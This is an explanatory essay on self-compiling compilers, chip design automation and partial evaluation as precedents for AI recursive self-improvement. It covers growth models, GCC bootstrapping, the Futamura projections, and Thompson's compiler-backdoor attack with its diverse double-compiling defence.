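# Computers designing computers: what self-compiling compilers and chip design automation show about self-improving technology

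## What does it mean for computers to help build computers?

Engineers use computers to make computers. Programmers write programs using other programs, and engineers design each generation of processors on machines that contain an earlier generation. Both practices are decades old, and they are long-running examples of a technology that contributes to its own improvement. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have compared them with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help make more capable AI systems. How far that comparison holds depends on how the older practices work and how much they have achieved.

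### Compilers and chips

People write programs as text called source code, but a processor can execute only machine code, a sequence of numbers in which each number or group of numbers stands for one elementary operation. A compiler translates source code into machine code. It might turn the line "total = price + tax" into four operations: fetch the price from memory, fetch the tax, add them, and store the result. Several sequences of operations usually give the same result, and some run faster than others, so a compiler's quality affects the speed of every program it translates. The compiler is itself a program with its own source code, which can even be written in the language that the compiler translates.

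A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors form a logic gate, a circuit that might, for instance, switch its output on only when both inputs are on. Many gates together form circuits that add and compare numbers and store data. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries the transistors and the wiring between them, and a processor is a chip (or a few joined together) that executes machine code. Nobody can draw a modern chip by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA), software that designs, lays out and checks chips.

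Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, forecast a doubling every year in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) and revised the forecast to a doubling every two years in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975).

The slower forecast has held up well. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page on fifty years of Moore's law. Nvidia's Rubin, a processor for AI work, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is about 27 doublings in 55 years. The comparison slightly favors Rubin because its transistors sit on two connected pieces of silicon, as HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*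 (2026) points out. Counting only one piece removes one doubling, and the pace is still only slightly over two years per doubling.

### A software loop and a hardware loop

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its own next round. Computing has two that matter here.

In the software loop, tools for making software help to make better tools. Suppose a programmer finds a better way to arrange machine code and adds it to a compiler's source code. The existing compiler translates the altered source code into a new compiler, which programmers then use for all their work, including building the next version. A new compiler may run faster than its predecessor, accept a more convenient language, or catch more of the programmer's mistakes. An ordinary computer can rebuild a large compiler within hours, but the programmer may need longer to think of the improvement.

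In the hardware loop, computers help to design and manufacture computers. Engineers write a description of what a chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software converts the description into logic gates, chooses a position for each gate, draws the wires and simulates the circuit to find errors. Computers then control the factory machines that print the pattern onto silicon, and they process the measurements that show whether the printing worked. The finished chips go into new computers, some of which engineers use to design the next chips. In 1965, Moore hoped that automated procedures might turn a logic diagram into working hardware without special engineering. Each cycle of the hardware loop takes years, and much of that time goes to factories, materials and physical tests.

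The compiler and chip design loops also affect each other. Compilers translate the source code of EDA software, and faster chips make compilers run faster. In both loops, people still choose what to build, find most of the improvements and judge the results. This human involvement does not rule out a comparison with AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the term recursive self-improvement to the whole range from humans doing nearly all the work to AI systems doing all of it.

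Proposals about AI make a similar distinction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a software feedback loop, in which AI systems develop better training methods and other software for their successors, from a chip technology loop, in which AI systems design better chips. Compilers are the natural precedent for the software loop, and computer-aided chip design is the natural precedent for the chip technology loop.

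### One bond, or interest on interest

A loop can exist and have little effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, illustrated this in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) with an imaginary man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. When a friend urges him to invest, he buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 too.

His income rises from $100,000 to $100,500 and stays there. The man in the story believes he has followed the advice because his earlier earnings did increase his earning power, but nothing he earns from now on will increase it again. Yudkowsky classed the self-optimising compiler as the same kind of one-time gain, because it makes itself faster once and then cannot improve itself further.

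If the man instead invests 0.1 per cent of everything he earns, interest included, he invests $100 in the first year. At 5 per cent interest, that adds $5 to his yearly income, and each following year adds slightly more than the last. This is a real loop, because higher earnings lead to more investment, which raises his earnings again. But it is extremely weak. His income grows by 0.005 per cent a year and would take almost 14,000 years to double. He would need about a century to add as much income this way as the single bond added at once, so a one-time gain can outweigh a weak repeated gain for longer than a lifetime.

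The third investor in the story starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. The bonds pay $5,000 in the first year, and $4,000 of that buys more bonds, so the second year's interest is $5,200. This is a compounding gain, meaning that each gain makes the next one larger. The holding grows by 4 per cent a year, doubles in about 18 years and reaches roughly $324,000 after 30, while the single bond still pays $500 in its thirtieth year.

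Strictly speaking, the investor who puts away 0.1 per cent also earns interest on interest, but his loop is weaker. Loop strength is how much a given improvement speeds up the making of the next one. Yudkowsky proposed testing it by imagining that an investor receives a $10,000 windfall and asking how his later income changes. If he buys one $100 bond every year regardless of his income, the windfall changes nothing in the long run. If he invests half of any money he finds, he puts $5,000 into bonds and his income rises by $250 a year. The equivalent test for a technology is to give its makers a much better version of their own tool and see how much sooner the next version arrives.

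The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in the comments on the post that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky granted that a process with poor enough returns could even go slower once its output fed back into it.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Ord sets out the possible shapes with an equation that is common in economic models. Let A be the level of a technology. Its rate of improvement is

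dA/dt = k × A^r

where k is a constant and the exponent r expresses how strongly the present level affects the speed of further progress. If r is 0, the level has no effect on the speed, and A grows linearly, by the same amount in each period. If r is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed. Growth is then exponential, a constant percentage per period. If r is above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, the percentage rate itself rises, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. That is hyperbolic growth.

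The table follows three quantities that start at 100 and gain 20 in the first period. The hyperbolic one has an r of 2.

| After period | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth in that period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 20% |
| 2 | 140 | 144 | 150 | 25% |
| 3 | 160 | 173 | 200 | 33% |
| 4 | 180 | 207 | 300 | 50% |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 600 | 100% |

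After two periods the three values are within about 7 per cent of one another, so imprecise measurements could not distinguish the curves. After five, the hyperbolic value is more than twice the exponential one. The hyperbolic quantity takes three periods to double, then one and a half to double again, then three quarters. Each interval is half the previous one, so the full series adds up to six periods, and the formula gives an infinite value at the end of period 6.

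Hanson's remark brings to mind exponents between 0 and 1. With r at one half, a quantity that starts the same way reaches about 218 after five periods, which is more than the linear quantity and less than the exponential one. It has a feedback loop, since it grows faster as its level rises, but its percentage growth falls in every period.

No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone who works with hyperbolic models expects one to. The claim is that a hyperbolic curve may fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, before some limit takes over. Exponential curves also stop fitting eventually, and many turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens.

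The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real loop runs in steps, because someone must finish a new compiler or chip before anyone can use it to make the next. The generation time is how long one step takes. If it can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord concludes that such a loop cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain per step. Even with this minimum, growth can still be faster than any exponential.

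The shape of progress also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so Ord notes that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Moore's law describes exponential growth in transistor counts, but computers may not have become more useful, or more helpful to chip designers, at the same rate.

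### What to ask of a loop

To understand any loop of this kind, we need to know which outputs become inputs to the next round, how much of the work those inputs do, and what else limits that round.

Every dollar of interest can buy more bonds, but a better tool speeds up further improvement only to the extent that it helps the people and programs making the next version. A compiler may produce much faster code for video games without helping compiler writers, if the compiler's own code gains nothing from the change. A new chip may have twice as many processing units as the old one, but a chip design program that cannot divide its work among them will finish no sooner.

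Even a large improvement to a tool has little effect if the tool accounts for little of the project's time. If engineers spend 10 days of a 100-day project waiting for their computers, computers ten times as fast would cut the project to 91 days, and infinitely fast ones only to 90. If they spend 90 days waiting, the same tenfold improvement would cut it to 19. The windfall test measures this share indirectly, by its effect on the finishing date.

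The pace of progress depends on whatever the tool does not speed up, which may be physical experiments, building a factory, a shortage of skilled people or customers' willingness to pay. A company's own schedule can also set the pace. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy and says chip makers treated it as a benchmark they had to meet to stay ahead of competitors.

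Moore gave an early example of such a limit in 1975, when he divided sixteen years of growth into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He saw no reason for chips to stop growing or for lines to stop shrinking at their usual rates. But he thought cleverness could add perhaps another factor of four, since the best designs already packed their components almost as tightly as possible. For that reason alone, he lengthened the expected doubling time from one year to two.

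## How does a compiler compile itself, and what does that gain?

A compiler is self-hosting if it is written in the language it translates, as the standard compilers for Go, Haskell and Rust are. The first version of such a compiler poses a problem because no existing compiler can translate it.

### Getting the first version to run

The solution is bootstrapping, which means building a tool with an earlier or simpler version of the same tool. Programmers often write the first version of a compiler in an older language that already has a compiler on the machine. They then rewrite it in the new language and use the first version to compile the rewrite. Bootstrapping is easier if another compiler for the same language exists. The developers of Clang, a C++ compiler, wrote its main parts in a subset of C++ that two older compilers could translate.

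A person can also do the first translation by hand. Douglas McIlroy wrote a compiler for TMG, a language for writing compilers, in TMG itself on a piece of paper. Following the rules he had written, he then translated the whole program by hand into assembly language, a readable notation for machine code with roughly one line per elementary operation. A simple program called an assembler converts assembly language into machine code. McIlroy typed the result into the PDP-7 computer that his colleague Ken Thompson was using, and TMG then had a working compiler.

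A compiler can run on one computer and produce machine code for another, so a new machine can get its first compiler from a machine that already has one. Some languages start out with an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly instead of first translating it into machine code. Interpreters are slow, but they can run a compiler like any other program, and that compiler can compile its own source code.

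### Hart and Levin's Lisp compiler

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin used an interpreter in this way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build a compiler for Lisp, a language John McCarthy had designed there for artificial intelligence research. They announced the compiler in AI Memo 39, an undated four-page note. The Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family* places it around 1962, and the final Lisp manual of August 1962 credits them with the compiler.

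A Lisp program is a collection of functions. *The First Lisp Compiler* (Olsen, 2022) describes how a user gave the compiler a list of function names. For each name, the compiler looked up the Lisp definition, translated it into equivalent machine instructions, and replaced the definition with them. Hart and Levin loaded the compiler into the interpreter as ordinary Lisp definitions and had it compile them. That run produced the machine-code compiler they distributed on tape.

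According to the memo, users could expect a compiled function to run about 40 times as fast as an interpreted one and to take up 70 to 80 per cent of the storage. Olsen attributes the size of the speed-up to the interpreter, which was not especially efficient. The compiler ran faster when compiled too. If the interpreted compiler had needed 40 minutes to translate itself, the compiled one would have needed about one minute. Compiling it again would have taken another minute and brought no further gain, because the compiler was no longer running through the interpreter.

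Speed had earlier been an argument against writing the compiler in Lisp. According to Blair, in an account of the structure of the Lisp compiler, Robert Brayton and David Park wrote the first one in assembly language, starting in 1957. Klim Maling wrote another in Lisp during the same period, but the group apparently dropped it because Brayton's would obviously be faster. Brayton left MIT in 1960, and his compiler then proved difficult to maintain. Hart and Levin's compiler was easier to change because it was written in Lisp, and it overcame the objection about speed by compiling itself. By 1980, according to *Portable LISP Compiler* (Griss and Hearn, 1980), most modern Lisp compilers were written in Lisp, and their structure went back to the work of Maling and of Hart and Levin.

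### Was it the first?

Hart and Levin's memo describes this as the first compiler that had ever compiled itself "by being executed interpretively". Many accounts omit that qualification and wrongly call it the first self-hosting compiler.

A US Navy laboratory in San Diego developed NELIAC, a dialect of the language Algol, in 1958. The laboratory's bootstrap process did not generate this first system, according to *A NELIAC-generated 7090-1401 compiler* (1961). But Masterson (1960), in *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC*, reported that the NELIAC compiler had generated a version of itself. NELIAC was therefore compiling itself by 1960 at the latest, still before Lisp. An Algol compiler for the Burroughs B5000 computer followed in 1961.

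Olsen thinks the first self-compiling compiler may have been Donald Knuth's method for translating expressions in a language called RUNCIBLE into assembly language, which Knuth wrote in RUNCIBLE itself. Lynn, in *Compiler Quest*, points to an earlier candidate, Corrado Böhm's 1951 doctoral thesis, which discusses self-compilation and presents a high-level language that can compile itself. The answer depends on whether a design on paper counts and whether a translator for expressions alone is a compiler.

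### The three-stage build

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a widely used set of free compilers for C, C++ and other languages. An ordinary build from source code compiles GCC three times, as GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains.

First, a compiler already on the machine, perhaps an old version of GCC or a different product, translates GCC's source code to produce the stage 1 compiler. Stage 1 then translates the same source code to produce stage 2, and stage 2 translates it again to produce stage 3. The build program compares the machine code of stages 2 and 3, file by file. If they match, it uses stage 3 to build the libraries that GCC's users will need.

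Stages 1 and 2 usually differ because different compilers built them from the same source code, and two compilers rarely produce the same machine instructions. Stages 2 and 3 have to be identical because the compilers that made them, stages 1 and 2, should behave the same way. In the manual's words, GCC should produce the same files "regardless of how it itself was compiled". A mismatch normally means that stage 2 compiled GCC incorrectly, and GCC's installation guide tells people to investigate and report it as a potentially serious bug.

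The comparison requires three builds, which take three times as long as one, according to OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC*, a guide for people who write operating systems. To save some of this time, stage 1 usually contains only the parts of GCC that handle the languages GCC is written in. Stage 1 only has to build stage 2, so it doesn't need a Fortran compiler, for instance.

### A worked example

An optimiser is the part of a compiler that looks for faster machine code with the same effect. Suppose a programmer adds a new one that cuts the running time of every program it handles by 20 per cent. The compiler itself should also run faster.

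| Compiler | Built by | Time to translate the new source code | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Stage 1 | Old compiler | 100 seconds | Stage 2 |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | 80 seconds | Stage 3, identical to stage 2 |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | 80 seconds | Identical to stage 3 |

Stage 1 contains the new optimiser, but the old compiler generated its machine instructions. It therefore produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. Stage 2 is one of those fast programs, so it does the same work as stage 1 in 80 seconds instead of 100.

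Further rounds bring no further speedup. The source code has not changed, and the optimiser applies the same rules to it every time, so it makes the same improvements and produces the same file. The times would keep falling by 20 per cent a round, from 100 to 80, 64, 51 and so on, if each round removed new waste.

The argument does not depend on these particular numbers. Write S for the new source code, and write C(S) for the machine code that a compiler C produces from it. Then

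stage 1 = old(S)

stage 2 = stage 1(S)

stage 3 = stage 2(S)

A correct compiler preserves what a program does. The old compiler is correct, so stage 1 does what S specifies. If the new compiler is also correct, stage 2 does too. Stages 1 and 2 may run at different speeds, but they must give the same output for the same input. Given S as input, stage 1 outputs stage 2, and stage 2 outputs stage 3. So stages 2 and 3 are identical files, and every later stage will be identical to them.

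Stage 2 is a fixed point, meaning that using it to compile the compiler's source code again produces an identical compiler. Self-compilation can change how fast a compiler runs, but the machine code it produces depends only on its source code and its input. Yudkowsky could therefore group the self-optimising compiler with the man who buys a single bond.

The proof also requires that the compiler always give the same output for the same input. A compiler that writes the time of day into its files will fail the comparison even if it makes no mistakes. On a few systems the files always appear different for reasons like this, and GCC's guide tells users there to switch the comparison off.

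GCC can get a little more out of self-compilation through a special build. One version of the compiler counts which paths through its own code it takes while it translates GCC, and the build uses those counts to arrange the next version's machine code better. In experiments with GCC 3.3, an old version, this made the compiler about 7 per cent faster at compiling C programs. The extra speed comes from new information about how the compiler runs, but it is a one-time gain, because measuring the same source code on the same job again would give much the same counts.

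Even the 20 seconds saved per build in the table may do little to speed up the next improvement. Suppose the programmer spends six working weeks, or 240 hours, on the next optimiser and rebuilds the compiler 500 times. The faster compiler saves 10,000 seconds, which is just under three hours, or about 1 per cent of the project's time.

### What self-hosting delivers

Programmers have better reasons than speed for writing compilers that compile themselves. One is that self-compilation is a hard test, because the compiler must translate its own large, intricate source code and reproduce itself exactly. GCC's guide recommends the full build partly because it tests the compiler more completely. The developers also use their own language every day, so they find its faults early. But self-compilation tests only the language features that the compiler's source code uses, so GCC also has a separate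 suite of test programs.

Self-hosting also makes it easier to move a compiler to a new kind of computer. The NELIAC group had a compiler that ran on a Remington Rand Univac computer called the Countess and produced code for it, and they wanted one for the CDC-1604. They first used the existing compiler to make a version that still ran on the Countess but produced CDC-1604 code. Then they used this version to translate the NELIAC compiler, which gave them a compiler that ran on the CDC-1604. They had to rewrite the part that chose machine instructions, but they did not have to write a whole compiler in machine code for a computer that had no tools yet.

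The benefit most relevant to self-improvement is a better language for writing the next version. Lynn compares the process to gaining levels in a role-playing game and demonstrates it with three very small compilers. The first accepts only a notation with a few fixed symbols and no named variables. This notation is so hard to write that Lynn planned the second compiler in ordinary notation, then converted it, largely by hand, into a form the first could accept.

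The second compiler handles functions with named variables, so nobody has to do that conversion by hand again. But each variable doubles the number of operations in the result, so ten variables would multiply it by about a thousand. Lynn's first priority was therefore an optimisation that leaves out the steps a variable does not need. Lynn wrote it in the more convenient notation that the second compiler allowed, and the second compiler translated it to produce the third.

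Large compilers grow in the same way. To add a feature to the language, developers first write a version of the compiler that can translate the feature but does not use it in its own source code, because the previous version could not compile it. Once that version works, the next version's source code can use the feature.

This gain can repeat because a better language makes it easier to write a better compiler, which can support a still better language. The fixed-point argument does not apply because the source code changes in every round, and the gains stop when the source code stops changing. In each of Lynn's rounds, a person decided what was wrong with the current compiler and wrote the fix. Compiler generators can do some of the writing, but someone still has to describe the language.

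### Properties that are missing from the source code

The fixed-point argument proves that a correct compiler reproduces itself, but an incorrect compiler can also reproduce itself. Programming languages use the word "else" to mark instructions to run when a condition fails. A compiler's source code might contain a single "else", in the part that translates "else". A faulty copy of the compiler that drops all instructions marked by "else" would drop these too when it translated the source code, so the new copy would have the same fault even though the source code is correct.

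Useful facts can pass from one compiler to the next in the same way. A compiler's source code might include a rule to insert the value of Pi wherever the word "Pi" occurs in a program, but not contain the digits 3.14159 themselves. The digits are in the machine code of the existing compiler, which puts them into the next one. Someone must have typed them in once, perhaps many versions ago.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a self-compiling compiler can hide an attack. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a hidden entrance whenever it translates a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which inserts both whenever the compiler translates a compiler. After one build, the attacker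 can restore the original source code, and the compiled compiler will still pass the hidden instructions on to each successor. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already raised the danger in a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system, which *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites.

The three-stage build does not protect against this. If the compiler that starts the process carries the hidden instructions, all three stages will carry them too, and stages 2 and 3 will still match.

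Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a check that uses a second, independent compiler. A user who has a compiler's source code and a machine-code file supposedly made from it first compiles the source code with the independent compiler. The resulting compiler should do what the source code specifies, but its machine code will look different from the suspect file, so comparing them directly would be useless. The user then runs this new compiler on the same source code. By the fixed-point argument, the output should match the suspect file exactly, as stage 3 matches stage 2. If the suspect file contains hidden instructions that the independent compiler does not insert, the two will differ.

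The independent compiler can be slow and produce slow programs. Its poor choice of instructions only makes the intermediate compiler run more slowly, just as the old compiler in the worked example made stage 1 take 20 seconds longer but did not affect stage 2. It must translate the source code correctly and must not contain the same hidden instructions, which is why the user picks one with a different origin. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as different build settings or a date written into the file. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but someone must still read the source code to find out whether it is safe.

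## Can a program generate compilers automatically?

Even a self-hosting compiler needs somebody to write its source code, but part of this work can be automated. A programmer writes an interpreter for the language, which is usually easier than writing a compiler, and a general-purpose tool turns the interpreter into a compiler. The tool can also process itself to produce a program that generates compilers.

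The technique, called partial evaluation, runs a program on the inputs already known to produce a faster program that takes the remaining inputs.

### Fixing one input

Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard (1989), in *MIX*, illustrate partial evaluation with a function that computes x to the power n. It follows three rules:

power(n, x) = 1, if n is 0

power(n, x) = power(n/2, x)², if n is even and above 0

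power(n, x) = x × power(n − 1, x), if n is odd

Suppose that n will always be 5, while x will vary. The value of n decides which rule applies, so a partial evaluator can follow the rules to the end without knowing x:

power(5, x) = x × power(4, x)

power(4, x) = power(2, x)²

power(2, x) = power(1, x)²

power(1, x) = x × power(0, x) = x × 1 = x

Putting the pieces together gives a new program with one input:

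power5(x) = x × (x²)²

For x = 2, the new program correctly gives 2 × 16 = 32. The original program tests n nine times, changes it four times and multiplies four times to get this answer. The new one only does three multiplications.

A partial evaluator is also called a specialiser, because it specialises a general program to a particular input. Specialising itself takes time. If it takes 20 seconds and makes each later run one second faster, it saves time overall from the twenty-first run.

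Specialisation is harder when the missing input determines which rule applies, as it does when x is known but n is not. The specialiser could expand all three rules, but then it would meet power(n/2, x) and power(n − 1, x), expand all three rules again for each, and never finish. *Tutorial on Online Partial Evaluation* (2011) warns that partial evaluation may run forever on a program that would normally stop. The specialiser therefore has to leave some function calls unexpanded. If it leaves too many unexpanded, it returns the original program with one input filled in, which is correct but no faster.

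### Three equations

An interpreter, int, takes two inputs, a program s and the data d for that program. The output of int(s, d) is whatever s should produce from d.

A specialiser, conventionally called mix, also has two inputs: a program p and the first of p's own two inputs, a. Its output is a new program that awaits the second input, b:

mix(p, a)(b) = p(a, b)

Everything else follows from this equation by substitution. People often run the same program on many different data, so it makes sense to specialise the interpreter to the program:

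target = mix(int, s)

target(d) = int(s, d)

The target program gives the same results as s but doesn't need the interpreter. Each time an interpreter reaches the line "total = price + tax", it must recognise an addition and find out which variables the names refer to. That work depends only on the text of the program, so mix can do it once in advance, leaving only the work that depends on the data. The target program is therefore s compiled into the language the interpreter is written in.

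Someone who compiles many programs this way runs mix again and again with the same interpreter. Since mix is itself a program with two inputs, it can specialise a copy of itself to that interpreter:

comp = mix(mix, int)

comp(s) = mix(int, s) = target

The result, comp, takes a program and returns its compiled version, so it is a compiler. Nobody wrote it by hand.

Someone who makes compilers for many languages runs mix(mix, int) again and again with different interpreters. The part that stays the same is now mix itself:

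cogen = mix(mix, mix)

cogen(int) = mix(mix, int) = comp

This program turns interpreters into compilers, so it is a compiler generator.

The three equations for target, comp and cogen are known as the Futamura projections. Yoshihiko Futamura, a researcher at Hitachi in Japan, published the first two in 1971. According to *The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024), the third, for the compiler generator, followed in a 1973 internal report, and researchers in Sweden and the Soviet Union seem to have found some or all of the projections independently.

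Futamura wanted to spare people a hard part of writing compilers: constantly separating what happens during translation from what happens when the translated program runs. An interpreter does everything at once, so its author can ignore the distinction. But in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process* (Futamura, 1999), a revised reprint of the 1971 paper, he described the method as "still in the conceptual stage" and could not say how efficient the resulting compilers would be.

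### The compiler generator reproduces itself

The obvious next step is to give the compiler generator the specialiser it came from:

cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen

The compiler generator produces an exact copy of itself. Like a compiler that compiles its own source code, it has reached a fixed point. Researchers in Copenhagen called this fixed point "the mixpoint".

In *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?*, Glück (2009) argued that the step deserves to count as a fourth projection. He also proved that any compiler generator, even a handwritten one, that can reproduce itself from some specialiser is exactly the one that mix(mix, mix) would give for that specialiser.

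Self-reproduction is not evidence of quality. Even a useless specialiser, which fills in the known input without simplifying anything, leads to a compiler generator that reproduces itself.

The step becomes useful when the generator receives a different specialiser. Suppose a programmer has an old compiler generator and writes a better specialiser, one that produces faster programs. The improvement then spreads in three rounds:

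| Round | What the old generator becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | A generator of compilers that produce faster programs, though the compilers' own code is still of the old quality |
| 2 | A generator of compilers whose own code is better too |
| 3 | A generator whose own code is also better |
| 4 | An exact copy of the generator from round 3 |

In each round, the latest generator processes the same new specialiser. GCC's three-stage build works similarly, but a compiler generator needs more rounds because it makes programs that make programs.

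Glück found that the quality of a generator depends only on the last three specialisers in the series. The process produces new generators as long as someone supplies new specialisers, and then it repeats old results. Improvement therefore comes from outside the loop, as it does when a programmer edits a compiler's source code.

### Getting mix to work on itself

For more than a decade after Futamura's paper, nobody got a useful result from implementing the equations for comp and cogen. In November 1983 Harald Søndergaard, a teaching assistant at the University of Copenhagen, discussed the problem with Neil Jones, who taught there. Jones hoped to have a working specialiser in time for a conference the following January. Peter Sestoft, an undergraduate, joined them in early 1984.

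The specialisers they built could process other programs, but not themselves. Each selected which function calls to expand as it ran, and its selections eventually went wrong. Some runs never finished, and others produced programs that were trivial or enormous. Sestoft once started an experiment, went to lunch and came back to an angry computer operator, because the output had filled the remaining 20 megabytes or so of the department's disk. The group began to call its designs TOUPE, for "Tomorrow's Outdated Useless Partial Evaluator".

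The solution, in the second half of 1984, was to make the decisions before specialisation. A preliminary step called binding-time analysis marks each variable in a program as static if it depends only on inputs that will be known during specialisation, or dynamic if it may depend on later inputs. Using these marks, the specialiser simplifies the static parts and leaves the dynamic parts for the new program.

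An ordinary run of mix(int, s) can work without the marks, because the specialiser has the program s and can detect what is known. But when mix specialises a copy of itself to an interpreter, s has not been supplied yet. Without the marks, mix cannot determine that future users will supply the program first and the data later, rather than the reverse. The result would have to handle both orders and other cases too, and would hardly be recognisable as a compiler. With the marks, mix can determine immediately which parts of the interpreter belong in the compiler and which belong in the compiled programs.

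In the Copenhagen experiments, compilers generated without binding-time analysis were typically about 100 times as large, and much less efficient.

However, decisions made in advance usually allow less simplification than decisions made with the actual values at hand, and the early analysis was crude. For instance, many Lisp interpreters store variables in a list of name-value pairs. The names are known during compilation but the values are not, so the analysis marked the whole list as dynamic, and the compiled program would have kept looking up names while it ran. To avoid this, a person had to rewrite the interpreter to keep names and values in separate lists.

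The October 1984 version worked well but still needed a person to mark the function calls. The group automated that step too in 1985 or 1986.

### What self-application gained

Jones and colleagues tested mix on an interpreter for a very small programming language. The interpreter had 176 lines, the compiler that mix made from it had 303, and the compiler generator had 1,062. The team timed each task in two ways on a Vax 785, a minicomputer.

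| Task | First method | Seconds | Second method | Seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Run a test program | int(s, d) | 21.82 | target(d) | 2.70 | 8.1 |
| Compile the test program | mix(int, s) | 1.42 | comp(s) | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Generate the compiler | mix(mix, int) | 15.68 | cogen(int) | 7.12 | 2.2 |
| Generate the compiler generator | mix(mix, mix) | 72.34 | cogen(mix) | 49.60 | 1.5 |

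The largest gain, a factor of 8.1, requires only one run of mix(int, s), which produces the fast target program without self-application. The compiler generated by self-application produces a textually identical target program in less time.

The tools also take time to make, so they save time overall only after repeated use. Generating the compiler takes 15.68 seconds and saves 0.82 seconds per compilation, so it saves time overall once twenty programs of this size have been compiled. Generating the compiler generator takes 72.34 seconds and saves 8.56 seconds per compiler, so it saves time overall once nine compilers have been generated.

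The last speed-up varies between specialisers. Glück cites a factor of 8.3 for one that works on a simple flowchart language. If the factor is above three, the three-round method should be faster than computing mix(mix, mix) directly. In *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators*, he reports a test on a flowchart language in which this method was faster and produced the same compiler generator that two other researchers had made by self-application two decades earlier.

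Making a specialiser more powerful can make self-application harder. The specialiser usually becomes a larger program that does more work at each step, and in mix(mix, mix) it has to do that extra work on its own enlarged text. Jones and colleagues reported that attempts to improve output quality often made self-application far too inefficient, and they deliberately kept mix simple.

### Partial evaluation in current tools

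Self-application is now uncommon in practice. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) lists several specialisers that can perform all three projections but describes them as impractical for doing so, partly because of their performance. By 2009, according to Glück, researchers usually wrote compiler generators by hand, using what they had learned from the generated ones. The best-known current systems use the simplest projection, mix(int, s), or something close to it.

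Tools that derive compiled code from an interpreter mostly serve languages such as JavaScript and Python, which usually start out with an interpreter. To make programs faster, developers may add a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates parts of a program while it runs. They must then maintain the language's rules in both the interpreter and the compiler. Any disagreement between the two is a bug, and such bugs regularly cause security holes in web browsers. Deriving the compiled code from the interpreter lets developers maintain the rules in one place.

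GraalVM, a system that runs programs in many languages, does this with a framework called Truffle. Developers write an interpreter in the form Truffle requires, and GraalVM specialises it to the user's program as the program runs. PyPy, an implementation of Python, uses a related method called metatracing. It detects loops that run often in the user's program, records what the interpreter does while running one, and compiles the recording. PyPy cannot compile anything until the program has run for a while, and it has to return to the interpreter if the program takes a path that is not in the recording.

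Specialising during a run makes the user wait. Many interpreters work on bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions, and GraalVM used to repeat much the same simplification for every addition in the list. In *Partial-Evaluation Templates*, Huemer, Prokopec and colleagues (2026) prepared reusable pieces for each kind of instruction in advance, using a hand-written generator and a binding-time analysis. In tests on GraalVM's interpreter for WebAssembly, a bytecode format for browsers and servers, this cut partial-evaluation time by up to 36 per cent and the warm-up before programs reach full speed by up to 17 per cent. As in Copenhagen, the preparation sped up compilation but left the full speed of the compiled programs unchanged.

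In *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*, Fallin and Bernstein (2025) wanted to compile programs before they run, using existing interpreters almost unchanged. Their tool, weval, specialises interpreters already compiled to WebAssembly.

The main obstacle is the loop at the centre of a bytecode interpreter, which reads the instruction at the current position, carries it out and moves to the next position. An ordinary optimiser analyses the loop as a single piece of code. Because the position changes each time round, the optimiser treats it as unknown and cannot simplify the code. With weval, the developer adds a few annotations to the interpreter that make the tool analyse the loop separately for each position in the bytecode. The tool then copies the loop's body for each instruction and deletes everything that instruction does not use, so the copy for an addition keeps only the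 code that adds.

The tool, weval, has about 5,000 lines of code. Fallin and Bernstein report that it made programs run 2.17 times as fast on average as they do in the interpreter of SpiderMonkey, an industrial JavaScript engine, and 1.84 times as fast as in the standard Lua interpreter. SpiderMonkey also has a conventional JIT compiler, but it does not work on the WebAssembly servers they built weval for.

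Researchers are still finding new uses for the first projection. *Retargeting an Abstract Interpreter for a New Language by Partial Evaluation* (2025) extends it to abstract interpreters, which work out facts about a program's possible behaviour without running it on particular data.

### Faster programs, same algorithms

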